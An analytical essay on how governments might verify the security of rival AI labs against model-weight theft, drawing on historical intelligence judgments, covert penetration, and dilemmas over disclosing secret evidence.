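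Officials' surprise at DeepSeek is weak evidence that intelligence agencies failed to foresee it, since the officials may have received a warning and not read it. Repetition has made the claim sound stronger than it is. AI Frontiers supported it by quoting The Cipher Brief, so the two count as one source. Amy Zegart, a Stanford specialist on intelligence and technology, said in a podcast that DeepSeek had surprised the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty (Economy and Zegart, 2025). She may well have good contacts, but she did not say how she knew about the CIA.

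The intelligence agencies probably gave little useful warning about DeepSeek, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. Officials' statements at the time lend it a little support. The White House said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Warner was among the legislators most likely to have seen a classified assessment, if there was one.

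If US intelligence agencies did fail to foresee DeepSeek's progress, they could have done better without more spies, because Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023 and private analysts had written about it. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's research was public and that Washington was caught off guard because it lacked people who could assess it. Fist also put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American models, so Washington was surprised partly because it had assumed a bigger lead. Another possible cause, according to AI Frontiers, is that analysts who watch chips and data centres can miss better algorithms. The restrictions on chips may even have encouraged such improvements. Mike Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission on China, told The Washington Times that engineers with fewer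 resources look for other routes.

A claim from February 2026 is a rare chance to check what American officials know about a Chinese lab. A senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, despite American export controls. The official added that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove signs of their use. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) also said the model could appear "as soon as next week", though it is unclear whether that came from the official.

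The model, V4, came out about two months later, on 24 April (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that it probably still relied on Nvidia chips, which fits the official's claim but does not show which chips or where they were. The official would not say how the government knew. If the claim is right, American intelligence can learn a good deal about a Chinese lab's hardware, including its likely location, but that is much less than knowing who there can copy the weights.

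In September, the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory was detailed, listing which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But the requests arrived at American companies' own servers, so the agencies could have learned most of this from the victims. The advisory shows that the agencies can watch what Chinese labs do to American ones, which is much easier than watching what happens inside a Chinese lab.

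Testing a rival's published models can also correct an outdated view of the rival. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China rejected the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. Their main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Because Zhipu had published the model, an American developer was able to test it and reported that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the example challenges the assumption that the lag was safe more than the estimate of its length.

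### An unfair sample

The errors did not all point the same way, so a verifier can't correct for them by being more suspicious or more trusting.

| Judgment | Direction of the error | What provided better evidence | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear thefts | None clear; the amount is still unknown | Seizures and visits to the sites | Partial answers over about a decade |
| Soviet biological weapons | Too low | Defectors | About 10 years after Sverdlovsk |
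| Soviet test yields | Too high | Studies of geology, then measurements on site | 12 years after the limit took effect |
| Iraqi weapons | Too high | Invasion and search | Two years |
| DeepSeek's models | Probably too low | DeepSeek published them | Weeks |

In most of these cases, analysts filled gaps in their knowledge with experience from their own countries or from the last crisis. They interpreted Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan as if they had taken place in Nevada. Western governments that had given up biological weapons assumed that the Soviet Union also saw little use for them. Analysts overestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons programs in 2002 after having underestimated them in 1991. In some cases they had plenty of information, but little of it was relevant to what they were guessing about.

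The delays are also longer than an AI verifier could tolerate. Ten years after a mistaken judgment about a lab's security, the lab's models will be obsolete, and anyone who stole them will already have benefited.

But these cases don't show how often intelligence is right, because failures are much more likely than successes to become public. Suppose agencies make 100 judgments and get 80 right. If inquiries expose half of the 20 errors, and only one in 20 of the correct judgments becomes public, outsiders will see ten failures and four successes. They will think the agencies are wrong 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Successes do occasionally become public, as when the Soviet Union admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty.

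A fairer test scores every forecast an agency makes. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this with 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The analysts were very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and their main fault was too little confidence. Their record suggests that the failure on Iraq is a poor guide to intelligence forecasts in general. But the researchers could score only forecasts whose outcomes they could find out, and an agency may never learn whether someone has secretly copied a lab's weights. Analysts who don't learn whether they were right also have little chance to improve.

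An AI verifier would need to judge how well a lab is guarded, and among the famous cases only the Russian reports dealt mainly with that. The judgments about Iraq, the Soviet laboratories and DeepSeek concerned whether a programme existed, how big it was or what it could do, and the test dispute was about the size of explosions. In the Russian case, American analysts had evidence from confirmed thefts, Russian officials who talked to the press, and colleagues who had been inside some of the sites. They could reasonably say that security was uneven and that insiders were the main danger, but not how much had gone missing. An agency watching a Chinese AI lab would start with much less information.

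## What if the verifier has broken into the lab?

A verifier with covert access to a lab, through a recruited insider or the lab's computers, could replace much of this guesswork with direct observation. Such access, called penetration, would also prove that the lab is compromised, because the verifier is itself an outsider with access to the lab's secrets.

### What a break-in proves

A break-in proves that the lab's security failed against at least one attacker, who used particular tools on a particular date. How far the attacker got also matters, because a verifier that can read the staff's email has not shown that it could copy the model weights.

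A break-in puts an upper limit on a lab's security level on RAND's scale. If a leading state's intelligence agency reached the weights through one of its standard operations, the lab is probably below SL4. If the agency needed a rare and costly operation aimed at this one lab, the lab is below SL5 but could be at SL4. Neither result shows whether the lab could stop a criminal gang.

For the leading American labs, the limit may already be low. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, which is too low to stop skilled government hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) repeats the finding without independent evidence. If the rating is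 right, a Chinese agency that broke into either company would learn more from how much effort it needed than from succeeding, because any lab at SL3 should fail against it.

The effort the verifier needed to break in is also the best guide to what weaker attackers could do. If the verifier exploited a mistake that any competent hacker could find, criminals may find it too. If the operation took two years and tools that only a few states have, its success is almost no evidence that criminals could get in. The verifier can judge this better than anyone else because it knows what the break-in required.

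If the verifier has broken in, equally skilled attackers probably could too. But the verifier may have been lucky. For example, an engineer with a grudge may have offered to help its government and would never have approached another. A country may also have advantages unrelated to skill, such as companies that supply the lab's software or family ties to many of the lab's staff. American companies make much of the software that the world's labs use, so the US government might overestimate how easily other countries could break into a Chinese lab.

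A failed break-in is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose a verifier thinks a lab is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that an attempt would succeed 20 per cent of the time against a weak lab and 5 per cent against a strong one. A success would raise the chance that the lab is weak from 50 to 80 per cent, but a failure would lower it only to 46 per cent, because most attempts fail against weak labs too. Ten independent failures would lower it to 15 per cent, but repeated attempts by the same team tend to fail for the same reason, so they would lower it by less. An agency that fails to get in through the network also doesn't learn whether it could bribe someone.

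A verifier sees a lab's defences in detail only where they have failed, so it will nearly always have less evidence when it judges a lab secure than when it judges one insecure.

### Finding another burglar inside

Breaking into a network can also reveal other intruders. In 2015, Israeli government hackers inside the network of Kaspersky, a Moscow cybersecurity company, saw hacking tools that could only have come from America's National Security Agency (NSA), according to South China Morning Post's *Israel hacked Kaspersky, then tipped off the NSA about what it found*. Israel told the NSA, which investigated and concluded that the Russian government had the tools. Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* quotes a New York Times report that Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documents showing Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's access to search for American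 secrets.

The break-in at Kaspersky is close to certain. The company discovered it when an engineer was testing a new detection tool, and published a report that did not name Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post. The evidence is weaker for Israel's responsibility and for what the Israelis saw. Both claims rest on unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers, and the newspapers may have used the same sources. Kaspersky denied knowing about the Russian hacking or being involved in it, and the NSA, the White House and the Israeli and Russian embassies declined to comment, according to Jewish News' *Israeli intelligence reportedly discovered Russian hack into U.S. files*.

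If the story is true, Israel learned something about Russian theft that it could hardly have learned from outside. Deciding whom to tell was easy because the victim was an ally, whereas a verifier that discovered a theft from inside a rival's lab would have to warn the rival.

### Warn the lab or stay silent?

A verifier that has broken into the lab benefits from the weakness it is supposed to judge. It can read the lab's research plans, and perhaps the government's instructions to the lab, but it will lose this access if it warns the lab, because the lab will fix the weakness. Calling the lab secure would be a lie, and giving convincing reasons for calling it insecure would lead the lab's staff to start looking for the verifier. The easiest choice is to say nothing, even if other thieves could use the same weakness.

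A simple rule describes the choice. The verifier should warn the lab if

p × L > V

where p is the chance that someone else steals from the lab, L is the loss that the theft would cause the verifier, and V is the value of the verifier's access. Suppose p is 20 per cent and L is 100, in arbitrary units. The expected loss is 20, so the verifier warns the lab if its access is worth 15 and stays silent if its access is worth 30. The lab is in equal danger in both cases.

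L includes only what the verifier would lose. A theft that helped terrorists make weapons would endanger the verifier too, but if the likely thief is the verifier's ally, the verifier may lose nothing, however much the lab loses. If the chance of theft is 20 per cent and the verifier stands to lose 50, its expected loss is 10, so it would not give up access worth 15, even if the lab stands to lose 500.

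The rule also assumes that a warning always prevents the theft and always ends the verifier's access. In practice it may do neither. A fuller version is

(p − r) × L > q × V

where r is the chance of theft that remains after the warning, and q is the chance that the warning costs the verifier its access. If r is 5 per cent, the warning prevents an expected loss of only 15. A verifier with access worth 30 would still stay silent if it were certain to lose that access. But if it could warn the lab in a way that left only a 40 per cent chance of losing it, the expected cost would fall to 12 and the verifier would speak up.

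The NSA faced a similar choice in about 2013, according to Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), a Reuters report citing people with direct knowledge of an official investigation. An employee or contractor had left some of the agency's hacking tools exposed on a remote computer, and admitted it soon afterwards. The tools exploited flaws in products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. The NSA didn't tell the companies, but set its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools. Because it saw no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, officials felt no obligation to warn the companies immediately, and the agency could go on using the tools itself.

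Because their sensors had detected nothing, the officials inferred that p in the rule was low. But the sensors could miss a thief who stored the tools without using them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA tools. Investigators suspected that the tools came from the exposed computer, but they had not ruled out a deliberate leak. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* mentions a hacked NSA server as another possibility. If the investigators' suspicion was right, someone had held the tools for up to three years while the agency's sensors detected nothing.

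### Watching the thief instead

A verifier has less of a conflict of interest if it breaks into the thief's network instead of the lab's. In mid-2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the computers of Cozy Bear, a hacking group with ties to Russia, and watched it for at least a year, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSVN. Security camera pictures showed who visited the group's office, and from these AIVD concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group. When Cozy Bear attacked the US State Department, Dutch information helped the NSA find the servers that controlled the attack, according to the newspaper de Volkskrant, as quoted by Security Affairs.

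De Volkskrant and a Dutch television programme investigated the story together, so their reports count as one source. They relied on six unnamed American and Dutch people, according to The Moscow Times (2018). The Dutch interior minister declined to discuss the report. The Kremlin has denied any government involvement in hacking the Democratic Party, which the United States also attributes to the group. The details about the camera make the story more credible, but no document or official statement confirms it.

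The Dutch gained nothing from the State Department's weaknesses, so they had no reason to want them to last. They still took a risk by helping, because the Russians might have wondered how the defenders knew where to look. But de Volkskrant reports that the Dutch access supplied valuable intelligence for years, so a warning does not always end an operation quickly.

A verifier could instead watch the foreign intelligence services most likely to steal from the lab. It could then warn the lab about a theft without losing any access it had inside the lab. But it would learn much less about the lab's defences than it would from inside, and it would miss any thief it was not watching.

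### What can others learn from its silence?

A third state may be tempted to treat the verifier's silence as reassurance, reasoning that if the lab were in danger, some state's intelligence service would have said so. The rule shows when this reasoning makes sense.

Suppose the third state thinks the lab is as likely to be exposed as sound. An exposed lab has the 20 per cent chance of theft used above, and a sound one has almost none. The state applies the simple rule, with the loss still set at 100.

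| What the third state knows about the verifier | Chance that the lab is exposed, after silence |
|---|---|
| It is inside the lab, and its access is worth 15 | Close to zero, because it would have warned the lab |
| It is inside the lab, and its access is worth 30 | 50%, because it would have stayed silent either way |
| It is inside the lab, and its access is equally likely to be worth 15 or 30 | 33% |
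| There is only a 40% chance that it is inside, and the value of access is equally uncertain | 44% |

The last row is the most realistic, because people outside the verifier's government are unlikely to know whether it has access to the lab or how much it values that access. In that row, the verifier's silence lowers the third state's estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent.

It should probably move even less for the most advanced labs. Access to such a lab is worth more to the verifier, but a theft from it would also do more damage. If the value of access and the loss from a theft both doubled, the decision whether to stay silent would be the same. But the agency itself gets the benefits of access immediately, while the loss is uncertain and falls mostly on other people, so agencies will tend to stay silent too often. After the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, critics of the Obama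 administration similarly argued that the government had put too much weight on gathering intelligence.

A verifier's praise for a rival lab's security is even weaker evidence of that security than its silence. A verifier that has broken into the lab wants the staff to feel safe, so it has a reason to call their security excellent.

### The verifier as a leak

Even a verifier that means no harm can make theft easier, because it may keep copies of what it finds. The NSA's operation against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei shows how much an intruder can collect. According to documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, the agency got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and monitored the communications of the company's executives (Sanger and Perloth, 2014, *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*). The German magazine Der Spiegel, quoted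 by Common Dreams (2014), reported that the NSA had copied a list of 1,400 customers and internal training documents, and had also reached the company's email archive and the secret source code of some products. In one document, the NSA complained of having so much data "that we don't know what to do with it", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*.

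This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the Israeli or Dutch story because it comes from the NSA's own documents. An internal presentation may exaggerate a success, but the agency had no reason to invent the operation. The documents came out because Snowden, a contractor with inside access, took them, so the NSA had exploited Huawei's weaknesses but failed to protect its own files from an insider.

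Huawei could no longer protect any data that the NSA took from it and kept. A lab would likewise be unable to protect a verifier's copy of its model weights. If a lab has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, and the verifier has a 3 per cent chance of losing its copy, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is about 8 per cent, so the verifier has raised the risk by more than half. If the weights later turned up on a criminal's computer, investigators would naturally blame the lab, and the verifier would have a strong incentive not to correct them.

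A verifier may also lose control of the tools it used to break in. The NSA learned that the Shadow Brokers had one of its most valuable tools, which exploited a flaw in Windows, and warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the group published the tool a month later, and that attackers used a modified version a month after that. The resulting attack, WannaCry, locked up computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017).

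The warning fits the rule, because the theft raised the chance that others would use the flaw and reduced the value of keeping it secret. But it came too late for the many users who had not installed the fix. Goodin adds that NSA officials failed to tell the public how serious the flaw was. Some security experts placed more of the blame on the Shadow Brokers and on users who hadn't updated their computers. That is fair, though neither would have mattered without the stolen tool. Other tools from the same collection ended up for sale to criminals, and CCDCOE notes that people adapted one that targeted Cisco products to work on newer versions.

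If someone stole the tool a verifier had used to break into an AI lab, the thief would have a tested way in. The verifier can also weaken the lab's security even if its tools are never stolen. Another intruder might find the opening it left. An engineer who has taken money from one intelligence service might take it from a second, and the first service has a reason to help that engineer keep the job.

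### Spying, theft or preparation for an attack?

When a host state discovers an intruder in one of its labs, it has to guess what the intruder wanted. The intruder might be a verifier checking the lab's security, a thief about to copy the weights, or a saboteur preparing to ruin a model in training. All three would need access to the same systems, because a verifier has to look at the machines that hold the weights to find out how well the lab protects them.

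The Huawei documents show that one operation can serve several of these purposes. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army, a question much like a verifier's. It also wanted to use Huawei's products to spy on the company's customers and, if the president ordered it, to launch cyberattacks. John Bumgarner of the U.S. Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, told IEEE Spectrum that the main aim was most likely to confirm American suspicions about the army. He thought a secondary aim was to search Huawei's code and designs for backdoors the company had built and flaws the NSA could use. Even if he is right, Huawei's security staff could not have told from the intrusion which aim mattered most.

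Hidden access is about equally likely whether the intruder intends to monitor the lab, steal from it or sabotage it, so finding that access barely helps the host state tell which. A huge outgoing transfer would suggest theft, and altered files would suggest sabotage. But the absence of both proves little, since a thief or saboteur who has not yet acted looks just like a spy who is only reading. A new order from the intruder's government could also quickly change the intruder's purpose.

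The listening device at OpenAI raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If a foreign state was behind it, which no court has established, any conversations it picked up could have helped that state steal the company's technology or judge how well OpenAI protected it.

A commentary in AI Frontiers points to the fine line between monitoring a rival's AI and stealing its secrets to get ahead, and recalls that botched spying missions nearly caused dangerous escalation during the Cold War. The commentary was about a proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A host state facing such threats has an extra reason to treat a spy as a saboteur.

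### When the inspectors are the way in

The same confusion can arise when the host state has let the inspectors in. In the 1990s, a UN commission called UNSCOM inspected Iraq's weapons programmes with help from American intelligence. The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* adds that Washington passed on the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material it had collected.

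Newspapers, citing sources in the UN secretary-general's office, also alleged that information from UNSCOM's work had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a March 1999 Washington Post report on a separate operation, in which American technicians who installed a camera system for UNSCOM in 1996 reportedly hid antennas in it to listen to Iraqi military commanders. They did this without UNSCOM's knowledge, and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons.

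One operation is confirmed, but the claim about hidden antennas rests on unnamed American officials. UNSCOM's current and former heads denied knowing about the antennas. A White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. The spokesman also denied that any of the intelligence was used to try to change Iraq's regime, but that denial doesn't clearly cover the choice of bombing targets. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, claimed that CIA paramilitary officers had joined the inspection teams, but he did not offer proof of all his claims.

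Iraq had reason to feel threatened whether or not it believed the newspapers, because the services whose messages Washington admitted intercepting also guarded Saddam Hussein. By March 1999 Iraq had banned the inspectors, and Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, feared that the spying charges would make future arms control agreements harder to verify. Any government that considers letting foreigners install monitoring equipment in its AI data centres is likely to remember the spying charges over the antennas in Iraq.

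### Which remedies could anyone check?

Several rules could make penetration less dangerous, but a rival has little reason to trust a rule that it cannot check.

| Remedy | What someone could check | What the host state could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Official review of secret software flaws | Records of decisions, if the verifier's own legislature may see them | Which flaws the verifier kept |
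| Anonymous warnings | Whether the flaw is real | Whether the verifier knows about others |
| Independent inspectors and equipment | Who employs the inspectors and what the devices contain | What inspectors tell their home governments in private |
| Ban on copying weights | A violation, if the copy turns up | That no copy exists |

The United States already reviews some software flaws through the Vulnerability Equities Process, created under President Obama. Several agencies decide whether to share a flaw that one of them has found or keep it secret, which is better than leaving the decision to the agency that wants to use it. But in 2017 a person familiar with the process told Reuters that the meetings had become less frequent, and two senators were trying to write the process into law. In these decisions, American officials weigh the intelligence they might gain against the risk to American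 companies and individuals. Damage to a Chinese lab would count only if it also hurt the United States. The process also covers only software flaws, so it would not help with a bribed engineer or a lab's careless access rules.

The argument for disclosure has probably become stronger since then. Ari Schwartz, who oversaw technology security at the Obama White House, told Reuters in 2017 that governments could no longer expect to keep flaws to themselves for very long. AI companies' backlog of newly found flaws supports that view. If a rival's AI is likely to find the same flaw within months, p goes up and V goes down.

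Anonymous warnings could further reduce the risk that disclosure exposes the verifier's access. The safest method is often to tell the maker of the software. When the NSA warned Microsoft, the fix went to every Windows user and did not single out anyone the agency had been spying on. But if the weakness is the lab's own mistake, such as a forgotten copy of the weights that too many employees can open, the verifier has to tell the lab itself, and the staff will ask how the sender knew.

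The lab should be suspicious of a warning about a flaw in its security, because a thief might send a false warning to make it move its weights somewhere less secure. But it can look for the flaw without trusting the sender, and should repair it if it is real. The lab cannot find out whether the sender has kept quiet about a second flaw, so it should not treat the warning as evidence that the rest of its security is sound.

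After the Iraq affair, a UN panel recommended in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) that the UN employ more of its inspectors directly, instead of borrowing them from governments, and buy its monitoring equipment independently. It also recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, a rule that UNSCOM's successor adopted. Iraq could have checked the inspectors' contracts and had a technician open a camera to look for an antenna. The one-way rule is harder to confirm, because the panel accepted that inspectors might need to discuss reports with the agencies that supplied them, and a well-informed question can reveal what the inspectors have found.

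A ban on copying weights would deal with the worst consequence of penetration, because the verifier could look without creating another copy for someone to steal. A state would find it awkward to promise this to a rival, because the promise implies that it is breaking into the rival's labs, and the law on peacetime spying is already unsettled. It could still impose the rule on its own agencies, but the rival could not confirm that they obeyed, since copying leaves the original in place. The lab can install hardware that limits how fast data leaves the machines holding its weights. This would slow anyone who tried to send the weights out over the network, including a verifier that ignored the ban.

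## How can a judgment be shared without exposing sources and methods?

A verifier that judges a rival's lab to be insecure will often want other governments to know. Those governments might press the host state to repair the lab's defences, or stop trusting the lab with their own secrets. They need evidence to believe the judgment, but the evidence may show the rival how the verifier got it. Carnegie and Carson (2020) call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*.

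### The gain and the cost

The incrimination benefit, as the two political scientists call it, is what a state gains by showing that another state has broken a rule, or that its own side has not. The adaptation cost is the harm a state suffers when others change their behaviour after learning what it knows. If a government publishes pictures of a hidden nuclear site, other governments with similar sites may move them underground. If it publishes an informant's report, the informant may go to prison or die. The dilemma arises only when both the benefit and the cost are substantial, because a state with nothing to gain stays silent and one with nothing to lose publishes.

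A rival that adapts to a disclosure can also ruin the case the disclosure was meant to support. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. According to an account that Carnegie and Carson quote, Serbian leaders then had the chance to go back, destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. It kept quiet, even though officials recognised that publicity would help other governments to act. Carnegie and Carson attribute this silence to the fear of adaptation. They acknowledge that governments also withhold such facts for other reasons, such as to use them in private bargaining.

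The verifier loses little to adaptation if the other side already knows about the method or can't readily change what it does. A verifier can't count on either with an AI lab, which can change its access rules quickly and at little expense. If the lab responds only by repairing the weakness, the verifier should welcome it, unless the verifier was exploiting that weakness itself. The main harm comes if the lab also finds the source.

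### The Cuban photographs

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba in about six minutes and took 928 photographs. By the following evening, interpreters had identified Soviet missile sites. The US government showed the pictures to its main allies on 22 October, hours before President Kennedy spoke in public, and soon released some of them to the press. Kent (1972), one of the CIA officers who carried the pictures to Europe, describes the disclosure in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*.

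The United States gained a lot by publishing the intelligence. Doing so showed that Moscow had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas, and it strengthened support for Kennedy.

According to a memo of 13 March 1963 quoted by Carnegie and Carson, American intelligence had revealed so much about its work, from collecting information to influencing policy, that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". On 29 March the CIA's director drew attention to the conclusion of the agency's damage assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

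These views came from people whose job was to keep secrets, so they had reason to stress the damage. Neither quoted passage contains an example of something the United States later failed to see. Fidel Castro complained about the flights in a speech on 23 October, so they were not secret. The Soviets probably learned more about how sharp the pictures were and how much an interpreter could get from them.

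Washington also lost control of the pictures within two days. It had told its officials in Paris to show journalists perhaps half of the set and not to allow copies. On the morning of that briefing, Kent learned that colleagues in London had already released the whole set. One Paris newspaper had printed a picture that Kent was not permitted to show.

### Who believed them?

People who trust the speaker can accept a conclusion without evidence, and several leaders barely needed the photographs. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at them for only a few seconds. President Charles de Gaulle of France said that Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent envoy with false information, though de Gaulle then examined the pictures with a reading glass. At a meeting of NATO's council, Kent showed only a map of the missiles' range, and nobody asked about sources.

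Journalists were harder to convince. The pictures they received had no place names, and officials would not say how many sites there were. Some British journalists suspected forgery and doubted that the pictures showed Cuba. A British intelligence officer asked the Americans for precise locations, which they had removed to protect their methods. André Fontaine of the French newspaper Le Monde had questioned the evidence in print, but he accepted that the pictures were genuine because Castro had complained about the flights.

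Few people could have judged the pictures for themselves. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, thought one missile site looked like a field cleared for a farm, or the basement of a house. Kent concluded that a handful of photo interpreters had convinced their governments and that nearly everyone else took their word for it. A page of access records from an AI lab would mean even less to most ministers, so a verifier would depend just as heavily on trust. The verifier may get less trust than the interpreters did, because Colin Powell also showed the world satellite photographs when he made the mistaken case against Iraq in 2003.

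### Saying less

Intelligence officers call it "scrubbing" when they remove the sensitive parts of a report before sharing it. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. First, recipients may be unable to use what remains. A peacekeeping force that hears only that someone has broken a ceasefire can't check the claim or gather more evidence. Second, recipients may be unable to judge whether the claim is true, and the state making it nearly always has a stake in the outcome. If Washington announced without giving reasons that a Chinese lab was insecure, its audience would have reason to doubt the claim because the United States competes with China in AI.

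A verifier can avoid much of this difficulty if it finds the same fact in public sources. Doyle reported in The Independent that researchers at King's College London bought commercial satellite images of North Korea for £1,500 each. They compared images from 1986 and 1990 and saw extensive construction at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. Anyone could buy the same images and check, and publishing them exposed no spy satellite. But the images showed only that North Korea had built something. The claim that the building hid a plutonium factory came from "US sources", so readers still had to take the most important part on trust.

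Public evidence is now easier to collect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a database that gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks independent researchers could build a similar one for AI without any government's consent. Such a database would help more with claims about data centres than about access to model weights. If a verifier tells researchers where to look, it must not cite what they find as independent confirmation, because that would count one source twice.

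The verifier can show more when it briefs only a few allies. Before seeing the Cuban photographs, John Diefenbaker, Canada's prime minister, wrote a note about how to prove the threat to international bodies. The photographs seemed to reassure him, but that evening he still suggested to parliament that a group of countries inspect Cuba. He explained the next day that his government believed the evidence and that the proposal was meant for use at the United Nations.

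Convincing an ally doesn't convince everyone whose support the verifier needs. In Carnegie and Carson's example of a vote on the IAEA's board, the United States might trust only countries such as Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the support of Ghana and Estonia.

### Lending the secret to an international body

Carnegie and Carson prefer to use an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to a few of the body's officials, who store it securely, check it and publish only their conclusions. Other governments then hear the conclusions from a body that has less of a stake in them than the state that supplied the evidence.

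A state that would not publish its judgment might still share it in a confidential filing. In an example with invented numbers, convincing everyone is worth 100 to a verifier, and losing its source would be a loss of 120. If publication would convince 90 per cent of the audience but certainly expose the source, the verifier would gain 90 and lose 120, so it would stay silent. A confidential filing might convince only 60 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of exposure. The verifier would then gain 60 against an expected loss of 12, so it would share.

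The United States helped fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but at first withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal developed procedures to protect confidential material, the United States supplied important evidence. According to Carnegie and Carson, this evidence helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

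Such a body can be useful even if its secrecy is imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. That may be tolerable when the evidence concerns a country with weak intelligence services. But the United States and China have the leading AI labs and some of the world's best hackers, so a filing about one of their labs could easily reach the government it was meant to be hidden from.

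No one has yet created a body that could do this for AI. Krawec thinks confidential reports on labs' hardware are a sound idea but not feasible soon, because they would require a central authority with the power to demand them. A body that only received volunteered intelligence would need less power, but it would still have to earn a reputation for guarding secrets and judging fairly. Rival states would have little reason to trust it at first.

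### What happened at the nuclear agency?

Carnegie and Carson tested their argument on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They assembled new data on the intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

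The first result fits Acton's observation in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that sharing seemed to have become more common, particularly during the agency's investigation of Iran. The cause is less certain, because governments had other reasons to help the agency after the 1991 discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. A count of secret disclosures can also include only those that came to light, and fewer suspected facilities could mean that countries were hiding them better. The study makes it more plausible that good protection encourages sharing, but an AI body could not expect the same results just by copying the IAEA's safes and rules.

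Carnegie and Carson also warn that a confidential system gives informed states influence over who comes under scrutiny, because they can start and stop sharing information as they choose. A verifier might know of four badly defended labs in a rival country and four in an allied one, and report only the rival's. Every report would be true, but the body's files would show four badly defended labs in the rival country and none in the allied one.

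The IAEA has some protection against this because, as Krawec explains, it compares what states volunteer about each other with what each state declares about itself and what the agency's own inspectors find. An AI body without inspectors would have only the information states volunteered about each other, their own declarations, and whatever was public.

### North Korea: telling inspectors where to look

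A verifier can also give its information to inspectors as a tip. Acton argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to confirm or disprove them. The inspectors can collect their own evidence, so the tip itself doesn't need to persuade the world.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had produced a small quantity of plutonium. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and nuclear waste, and the samples did not match. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two odd gloves and said there should be two more somewhere (IAEA, 1993). There was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared, though the samples could not show whether the excess was grams or kilograms.

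Another government then told the agency about possible waste sites at Yongbyon. In September 1992 two of the agency's officials visited one of them, a building that their hosts said had a single storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. Pictures taken that autumn showed a second site being covered with earth, its road removed, and trees and shrubs planted. The agency also had earlier pictures in which the site resembled other stores for radioactive waste (38 North, *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon*, 2023).

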